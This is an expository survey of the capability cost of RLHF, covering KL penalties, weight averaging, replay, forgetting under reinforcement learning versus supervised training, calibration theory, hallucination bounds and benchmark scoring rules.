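The KL penalty measures changes only on customer prompts, and just 2.6% of the sampled prompts were questions about a supplied text. If an update changes the answers to those questions by a KL divergence of 5 and leaves all other answers alone, the average divergence rises by 0.026 × 5, or 0.13. At β = 0.02, that lowers the reward by 0.0026, which a tiny improvement in the other 97.4% of answers would offset. If a kind of prompt never occurs in the training set, the model's answers to it can change completely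 without any penalty.

The direction of the comparison also matters. The KL penalty averages over answers that the new model writes, so it penalizes the model very little for no longer giving an answer. For example, if a reference model gives a short phrase half the time and a full sentence half the time, a new model that always writes the sentence loses only about 0.014 of reward at β = 0.02.

The pretraining term averages over real text instead. Apart from a constant, it equals

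$$-\gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

where p_text is the distribution of the pretraining text. If the model gives almost no probability to something that is common in that text, log π(x) becomes a large negative number and the cost is high. The text also covers many more subjects and formats than the customer prompts do.

The 1.3B model was a poor choice for testing the KL penalty. At that size, most of the few-shot SQuAD loss had probably happened during instruction tuning, so the experiment mainly shows that a KL penalty can't undo such a loss. It is much weaker evidence on whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the 175B model's 14-point loss during reinforcement learning.

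*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (revised in 2024) tests that question more cleanly, because its baseline is the model just before RLHF. The researchers trained a 3B model using PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting only partly, and another method balanced reward and forgetting better.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

The researchers compared model averaging with several other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data are public. They tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then applied RLHF using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

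Their main experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on those answers and used the updated model in the next round.

As the reward rose, scores on SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation kept falling. The average score on "common sense" tests rose, then fell. That group includes RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam, so the paper's "reading comprehension" results cover only the reading tests with written answers. InstructGPT's largest reading losses were also on those tests.

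The researchers then tried to keep the reward while losing less on the tests:

| Method | How it limits forgetting |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training after two, four, six or eight rounds |
| Weight penalty | Charges the model for moving its weights, by the size of each change (L1) or its square (L2) |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Allows only changes to a weight matrix that are the product of two much thinner matrices |
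| Knowledge distillation | Charges the model for giving different output probabilities from the earlier model |
| Model averaging | Trains normally, then interpolates between the weights before and after RLHF |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the training data |

LoRA works by restricting how the model can change. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but a LoRA update of rank 16 has only 32,000 adjustable numbers. Too tight a limit also stops the model from learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The researchers needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, but rank 16 was enough when they applied it to the attention layers as well.

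All of the methods that work without pretraining data reduced the tax, and all of them reduced the reward. Averaging beat nearly all the others, in the sense that it lost less on the tests at a given level of reward. The formula is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

where θ_0 holds the weights after instruction tuning and θ_RLHF holds the weights after RLHF. Here α is the share of the later model, whereas in the formula that Harmon and colleagues use it is the share of the earlier one. Averaging needs no extra training, so a developer can try many values of α on a model that is already finished.

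The paper recommends α = 0.2 and reports that it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By the paper's own formula, this would make the model four fifths instruction-tuned model and one fifth RLHF model, so it is surprising that the model would keep the whole reward. The recommendation may have the two shares swapped, so it would be worth trying both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.

### Different ratios for different layers

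It isn't obvious why the average of two sets of weights should work at all. The paper offers an explanation based on a much simpler system, a classifier that relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p. Two such models share n_o of their features. If their tasks are similar, the accuracy of each model alone and of the average is

$$A_{\text{single}} = F\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad A_{\text{avg}} = F\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

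where F is an increasing function. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the averaged model performs like a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. If each model has 20 features and they share 10, the average does as well as a model with about 27. If they share all 20, nothing is gained. Averaging also gains nothing when the tasks are unrelated, because one model's features are then no help with the other's task.

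Reading a passage and chatting with a user both depend on knowing what words mean, and the early layers of a network tend to handle such basic features, so the researchers expected averaging to help most there. They divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the test scores, and they saw the same with DPO and PPO. The result fits the explanation, although a classifier with a list of separate features is a very rough model of a language model.

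They went on to give each part its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]} = \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{RLHF}} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_0, \qquad \frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3}{3} = \alpha$$

The method keeps the mean ratio α fixed and looks for the three ratios that give the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, the researchers have the RLHF model write answers, keep about 2,000 high-reward answers, and choose the ratios that make them most probable.

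The method uses no reading questions, which helps when a developer wants to protect skills that nobody has listed. The researchers also tried an existing method, AdaMerging, using labelled reading questions to fit a separate ratio for every layer, but it did little for common sense. When their own method used more ratios, with six or nine parts instead of three, the reward rose but reading scores fell, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

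The researchers also applied the three-part method to two publicly available 7B assistants. Reading scores are F1 and translation scores are BLEU. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the model's answers above its own.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense (%) | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
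| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, so the repair caused no measured loss in these models. But the improvements are small, and the table has no margins of error. It also leaves out the instruction-tuned models from which DPO began, so readers can't tell how much of the tax was removed. A gain of 1.46 points in reading F1 would recover most of the loss if Zephyr-7B-β had lost 2 points during DPO, but only a small part if it had lost 10. The paper concludes that the tax "has not been fully eliminated".

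### Replay compared with averaging

Mixing in pretraining text, or replay, worked well for InstructGPT, and the OpenLLaMA results clearly disagree only on common sense. Replay did worse than averaging on those tests, whereas PPO-ptx, the InstructGPT version of the mix, had beaten GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Replay also did worse than averaging on translation, where PPO-ptx had likewise remained below GPT-3. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension, measured by SQuAD and DROP, the tests on which OpenAI had shown that the mix worked.

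The experiments also differ in ways that could affect the outcome:

| | InstructGPT | OpenLLaMA-3B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF method | PPO | Rejection sampling fine-tuning |
| Amount of pretraining text | 8 passages per RLHF answer | Up to 4 tokens per token of RLHF data |
| Extra weight on that text | Gradient multiplied by 27.8 | None |
| Baseline for the tax | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
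| Comparison with averaging | No | Yes |

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning lasted 256,000 episodes, so its models saw about two million pretraining passages. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens each, that is at most 4 billion tokens. The OpenLLaMA experiments used up to four times the 400 million tokens of RLHF data, or 1.6 billion tokens. This is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data. (The paper gives 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, neither of which fits its own token counts.)

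The OpenLLaMA researchers suggest that such a small sample leaves some skills out. This is plausible for translation, because passages that pair French with English are presumably rare, but less convincing for common sense, which ordinary text constantly requires. The sample also doesn't have to contain every fact to be useful. If training shifts all old facts in the same direction, as Palit and colleagues found in a small model, retraining on some of them might correct the shift for the rest.

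The difference in baselines favours averaging, because a comparison that starts from the instruction-tuned model leaves out losses from instruction tuning. Averaging with that model can reverse losses from RLHF but not these earlier ones, whereas pretraining text can also reverse some of the earlier ones. In the 1.3B InstructGPT model, instruction tuning lowered the few-shot SQuAD score by 12 points, but after RLHF with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) the score was only half a point below GPT-3's.

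The choice of method may depend on access to the pretraining data. OpenAI could use GPT-3's training data, but someone who downloads an open model often can't get its training data and has only the weights. A laboratory with both could add pretraining text during RLHF and average the weights afterwards.

### Merging models that have moved far apart

Weight averaging has had mixed results since. When Harmon and colleagues tried it in 2025, it made two of three models worse, and they concluded that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. They suspected that the weights had moved too far apart, which is a reasonable explanation.

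A network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b can double the input with weights (2, 1) or (1, 2). The average of these weights is (1.5, 1.5), which multiplies the input by 2.25, slightly more than the correct 2. The weights (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) also double the input, but they are further apart, and their average of (2.25, 2.25) multiplies it by about 5. Since all four versions compute the same function, the larger error comes from the greater distance between the weights.

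The OpenLLaMA researchers averaged the model's weights from before and after a single stage of preference training. Harmon and colleagues did the same for extended training on code or reasoning, which probably changes the weights much more, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* also measures success by average scores, whereas Harmon and colleagues count the individual answers that change. The one merge that helped gave OpenThinker-7B small overall gains, but the merged model also got a moderate number of questions wrong that the unmerged model had answered correctly. Zephyr's gain in reading could hide similar losses on individual questions.

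### Training that changes the model less

These repairs keep the main training method and try to limit its side effects. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked in *RL's Razor* whether some methods cause less forgetting to begin with. For each of three new tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools), they trained some copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and they used no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six older skills, with benchmarks that included MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

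A method can look harmless because the model learned very little from it. To account for this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best scores on earlier tasks at each level of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the earlier scores nearly unchanged. Supervised training reached similar skill on the new task but lowered the earlier scores, most severely in mathematics.

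They found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task:

$$E_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here τ is the set of prompts for the new task, π_0 is the original model and π is the trained one. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total size of the weight changes (L1) explained only 34%, which may be part of the reason weight penalties did worse than averaging on OpenLLaMA. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

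The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the model gives these probabilities:

| Label | Original model | After removing wrong answers | After training on the label 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
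| 8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained models are always right. Reinforcement learning tends towards the middle column because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. The divergence of that column from the original, KL(π‖π_0), is log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Supervised training copies the labels it is given, and if every label is 8, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.20. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution with the smallest KL(π‖π_0). Their empirical law uses the reverse divergence, KL(π_0‖π), but in the image experiment KL(π‖π_0) predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

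Supervised training doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the researchers calculated the labels that would change the model least and trained on those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In another test, a model trained on the outputs of one that had been through reinforcement learning did as well as its teacher on both new and old tasks. How much a model forgets depends on how close the training answers are to what it would have produced anyway. The researchers also compared four methods on the chemistry task, and the model forgot less with the two that trained it on its own answers, whether or not they also penalised wrong ones.

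This seems to contradict InstructGPT, whose largest model lost far more on few-shot SQuAD from reinforcement learning than from instruction tuning. The kind of reward could explain the difference. Training with a right-or-wrong reward stops changing the model once every answer is correct, whereas a reward model can nearly always score some other answer a little higher, so training continues to change the model.

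The OpenLLaMA experiments support this explanation. Rejection sampling fine-tuning also trains a model on its own answers, yet reading scores fell throughout. If no two answers tie, picking the best of n answers shifts the distribution by a divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 32 answers, that is about 2.5 in one round, and there were ten rounds. When half the answers are right, the figure for removing the wrong ones is only log 2, or about 0.69, after which none are left to remove.

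Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from both methods in the released models they compared. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers trained with GRPO, forgot a lot in many categories, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. But those models differ in their data and amount of training. Shenfeld and colleagues controlled for both much better, although they tested only a 3B language model that was already an assistant and did not use SQuAD or DROP.

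Their law gives developers a warning sign they can measure during training, without knowing in advance which old skills are at risk. Relying on it alone would be risky, because it left 29% of the variation in the language models unexplained, and Ouyang and colleagues had already found that a very strong KL penalty on the training prompts did not restore the reading scores.

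## Theoretical arguments on whether the cost is inherent

Experiments can show that a repair works, but showing that no better repair exists requires a proof about every possible model. Theorists have attempted such proofs for three separate problems: worse prediction of ordinary text, lower benchmark scores, and invented facts. These problems are easy to confuse, but a proof that one is inherent doesn't settle whether the others are.

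### Predicting text and answering questions

Worse prediction is the hardest of these costs to avoid. In pretraining, a model π learns to minimise its average surprise at real text:

$$E_{x \sim p}[-\log \pi(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here p is the distribution of the text, and H(p) is its entropy, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The KL term is zero only when π equals p, so any change to a model that matched the text perfectly would make its predictions worse. Real base models only approximate p, so later training could in principle improve them. But RLHF optimizes for a different goal, and Bai and colleagues' models became worse at predicting Stack Overflow answers.

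A model that predicts text worse can still answer questions better. Suppose that 70% of the web pages that discuss whether coughing can stop a heart attack correctly say no, and 30% say yes. A base model that matches those proportions has an average surprise of 0.61 (in natural logarithms), the lowest possible. If training raises the probability of "no" to 99%, the average surprise more than doubles, to 1.39, because the model now assigns only a 1% probability to the answer on the mistaken pages. But its sampled answers are right 99% of the time instead of 70%.

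*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a method meant to preserve a model's abilities. It defines the tax by benchmark scores, but these are hard to constrain during training, often because they can't be differentiated. The method constrains a loss instead, so it protects the scores only to the extent that they track that loss.

### How a reward changes confidence

Most RLHF systems in 2026 still penalise KL divergence from a reference model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This objective has an exact optimum, which shows what the training does to a model's confidence. For a single prompt, define

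$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every π, and the last KL term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model. It shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with high rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that π* can't include an answer to which the reference model gave zero probability.

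Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, A earns 1 more reward than B, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies A's share by e², or about 7.4, relative to B's:

$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60%, and training raises it to 92%. If the reward carries no new information about which answer is right, A is still right 60% of the time, so the trained model is overconfident by 32 points. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after RLHF, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) describes the loss of calibration after post-training as severe.

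With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the optimum is far more extreme. A reward difference of 0.1 means the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer A only about 52.5% of the time. Dividing 0.1 by 0.02 gives 5, so A's odds would be multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability would rise from 60% to 99.6%.

Actual training stops well short of this. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the highest reward a model could reach at each level of divergence, on a safety task and a summarisation task. PPO and GRPO fell substantially below that limit, while choosing the best of several sampled answers came close. The derivation therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

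### Rewards that track the truth imperfectly

This objective doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. If the reward model tends to favour true answers, its preference is evidence, and the trained model should become more confident. But the increase in confidence may be larger or smaller than the evidence justifies.

Suppose the reward model always gives one answer 1 more than the other and favours the true answer with a fixed frequency, whichever answer that is. The original model is calibrated at 60% for A, and β is again 0.5. After training, the model's more probable answer is always the one the reward model favours:

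| How often the reward favours the truth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 88% |

The same training can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. With an 80% reliable reward, accuracy rises by 20 points even though the model becomes overconfident. A larger β, of about 0.72, would prevent the overconfidence, because the evidence from this reward should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and e^(1/β) equals 4 at that value. But a single β can't suit every subject if the reward model is more reliable on some subjects than others.

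Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more general result, which holds for any score s as well as the reward that the model trains on:

$$E_{\pi^*}[s] - E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(s,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the change in accuracy when the model samples its answers. The right-hand side is positive if the reference model's correct answers tend to get high rewards and negative if its wrong ones do. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether accuracy falls or rises. In the original example, with A favoured, accuracy rises by 32 points if A is right and falls by 32 if B is right.

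The covariance depends only on the reference model and the reward, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training by sampling answers to a reading test, grading them for correctness, and scoring them with the reward model. But with a β as small as InstructGPT's, the few answers with the highest rewards would dominate the estimate.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that errors in the reward do more harm when they are larger and when β is smaller. They recommend averaging several reward models to reduce these errors.

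This theory covers one prompt at a time and assumes that training optimises the answer to that prompt. InstructGPT's training prompts included few reading questions, so its reading scores changed mostly because reading and conversation use the same weights. Whether that kind of damage is avoidable depends on whether a network has enough capacity for both skills.

### Whether a network has room for both skills

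A developer could keep both the base model and the assistant and send each request to whichever handles it better. If the routing worked, the pair would score no lower than the base model on any benchmark, but it would need about twice the memory. A single network large enough to contain both could do the same. Lower benchmark scores are therefore avoidable in principle, given enough capacity, but a small network may have to lose some of one skill to improve another. This fits Anthropic's finding that alignment training lowered the scores of small models but not large ones, although in OpenAI's results the largest model lost the most.

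Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns the capacity argument into geometry. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the model's internal representations. Training moves those representations a distance of at most B, which the KL penalty limits. If the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction is α, the greatest safety gain available for a capability change of Δ_C is

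$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate for one capability as cos²α. When the rate is 0, training can improve safety without affecting the capability. When it is 1, by Young's account, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability.

That last statement is true only when the directions are opposed. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the same tax rate can accompany a gain or a loss. This can be seen by setting B to 1 and moving the model directly towards safety:

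| Angle α | Tax rate | Capability change | Greatest safety gain with capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Young's tax rate is highest at 0°, where safety and capability rise together and alignment brings a bonus. The rate measures how closely the two are linked, not how much capability is lost to alignment. A separate result in the same paper does allow for a negative tax.

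The more useful part of the theory divides the tax rate into a part that remains at any size and a part that shrinks as the network gets wider:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

Here τ₀ comes from capabilities that are related to safety in the data itself, m′ is the number of unrelated capabilities, and d is the width of the representation. The formula assumes that unrelated capabilities point in random directions, so they overlap with safety only by accident. With 100 such capabilities, the accidental part is 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as the width, the accidental part doesn't shrink.

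Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing width. If it falls towards zero, larger models will solve the problem, but if it levels off, there is a lasting conflict. InstructGPT's scores don't fit either pattern. On few-shot SQuAD, reinforcement learning slightly raised the 1.3B model's score and lowered the 175B model's by 14 points. This could still be consistent with the theory if the larger model had moved further from its starting point, because the loss depends on B as well as the angle, so a fair test would have to measure both.

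The theory's assumptions are also quite strong. It treats the effects of training as small and linear, and it represents safety as a single direction, based largely on research into how models refuse requests. RLHF also changes the tone, length and helpfulness of a model's responses, and these changes may not share one direction. Young notes that earlier findings, such as the success of model averaging, are consistent with the theory but aren't evidence for it, because they would fit any theory that allows for everything from full conflict to independence.

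Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They project each safety update so that it avoids directions that matter to general abilities. This can work only if the remaining directions are sufficient for the safety training.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes "alignment impossibility" theorems, which suggest that removing a specific behaviour may be impossible without harming general capabilities. But the KL-penalised optimum makes unwanted answers rarer without removing any that the reference model could produce, because e^(r/β) is always above zero. A theorem about complete removal therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF must lower a reading score.

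### Is the tax a design choice?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the tax is a design choice which developers can avoid with wider networks, better data or a different architecture. The preprint covers 63 base models from 16 families. Its main measure compares each model with the next larger one in its family:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}}$$

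γ is negative when HellaSwag scores rise while TruthfulQA scores fall, which Amin calls the tax phase. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores is −0.989. In most families, γ turns positive above a certain size, from 120 million parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon.

These benchmark scores come from base models of different sizes, so they don't measure an alignment tax. The sign of a model family's γ doesn't determine how much performance the family loses in RLHF.

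The negative correlation may not reflect a lack of capacity either. A very small model may not have learned the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. As models grow, they may first learn what people commonly say and only later learn which of those claims are false, so truthfulness could fall and then recover. Amin acknowledges that earlier researchers had found this pattern.

Some of the evidence for a design choice comes from dividing both scores by the width of the model, which turns the correlation positive in all five families tested. Invented scores show how this can happen by arithmetic alone:

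| Relative width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag ÷ width | TruthfulQA ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 23 | 20 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 21 | 12.5 | 5.25 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. After the division, both columns fall and their correlation is 0.99, though the models have not changed. Amin admits that the division can create a spurious positive correlation and offers measurements of the models' internal representations as separate support.

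Those internal measurements are of coupling, which here means the similarity between a model's internal states on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. They don't involve benchmark scores. Amin reports that coupling rose from 0.025 in Qwen2.5 at 1.5B to 0.830 in a Qwen3 model of similar size, and attributes this to better training data, but concedes that other parts of the training changed between the two generations. The preprint also compares a 4B Gemma model before and after RLHF, and finds that coupling rose from 0.871 to 0.952. A developer can't tell from this increase whether the model answered more questions correctly.

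### Why base models invent facts

The best-known argument that hallucination is unavoidable applies to base models. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that fits its training text well must invent certain kinds of fact. Their example is a claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability. But if the model makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

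The proof rests on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how often new items will turn up. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in future text will be ones that the sample didn't contain. A model that matches the text must therefore spend about 20% of its statements on facts it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. With at least 99% probability,

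$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

Miscalibration here means a mismatch between how often the model produces statements and how often those statements occur in real text. The small terms vanish if the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

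The bound doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums. It also doesn't cover closed-domain hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why those must occur, because a system can check its answer against the supplied text. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a loss of reading comprehension.

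Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". For questions with arbitrary answers, such as birthdays, their bound is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the error rate, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration. For a question about someone's birthday, |E| is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate must then be at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

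A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, which raises δ. If it answers every question with "I don't know", it makes no errors, but δ is large because the model gives that reply far more often than people write it. In this case, the model can be more truthful only because it predicts text less well. A developer who wanted to keep the base model's fit to its training text would also have to keep its invented facts.

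Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstains. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so its hallucination rate can't be zero, but it can be very low. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same distinction between a zero rate and a very low one in its title.

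### Why assistants keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute assistants' tendency to invent facts, even when they can abstain, to the way researchers score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, keeps the same explanation.

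Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's chance of being right is c, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever c is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday at random. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

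Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which doesn't follow from its formula and would lower the threshold to about 67%. The penalty of 1 in *TruthRL* corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

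Under this rule, a loss of calibration can also produce invented facts, so a better scoring rule helps only if the model's confidence is reliable. If RLHF raises a model's confidence from 60% to 92% but the answer is still right only 60% of the time, the expected score for answering, calculated from the model's confidence, is a gain of 0.68 points, while the actual average is a loss of 0.6.

The same behaviour can count as a tax or a bonus depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a model is 60% confident on 40 of 100 questions, and training teaches it to abstain on those. It gives up 24 right answers and avoids 16 wrong ones, so ordinary accuracy falls by 24 points. But if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, those 40 questions contributed 24 − 48 = −24 points before training and contribute 0 after it, so the score rises by 24.

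A model that declines to guess will always lose some points on a test such as DROP, which gives no credit for abstaining, but it loses none on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy can't reach 100% on real-world questions anyway, because some have no available answer.

The mathematics shows what a model would do if training maximised its benchmark scores, but whether developers train that way is an empirical question. RLHF uses human preferences, and Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that it reduces some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions. Shi and colleagues' experiment supports the argument more directly, because rewarding only correct answers during training made their models stop declining to answer.

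### The case for a negative tax

A forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that alignment can make models more capable as well as safer. Its main example is RLHF, which researchers developed for alignment. Every leading laboratory, including those with little interest in safety, adopted it because it made models much more useful. The post also cites OpenAI's o1, crediting rewards for individual reasoning steps with improving both the model's problem-solving and its resistance to misuse.

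Several readers objected to the baseline. One argued that RLHF combines preferences for helpful answers with preferences for harmless ones, and that a laboratory that rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a more capable model. By that comparison, harmlessness training still reduces capability. Another pointed out that a laboratory could spend the same money on improving capabilities directly, so alignment is free only if it is the cheapest way to improve them.

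The post replied that some alignment methods may be the most cost-effective way to gain certain abilities. That may be true, but RLHF's popularity doesn't establish that it is the most cost-effective way to improve factual accuracy or reading comprehension. Customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 because it did what they asked, and a model can get much better at that while its DROP score falls.
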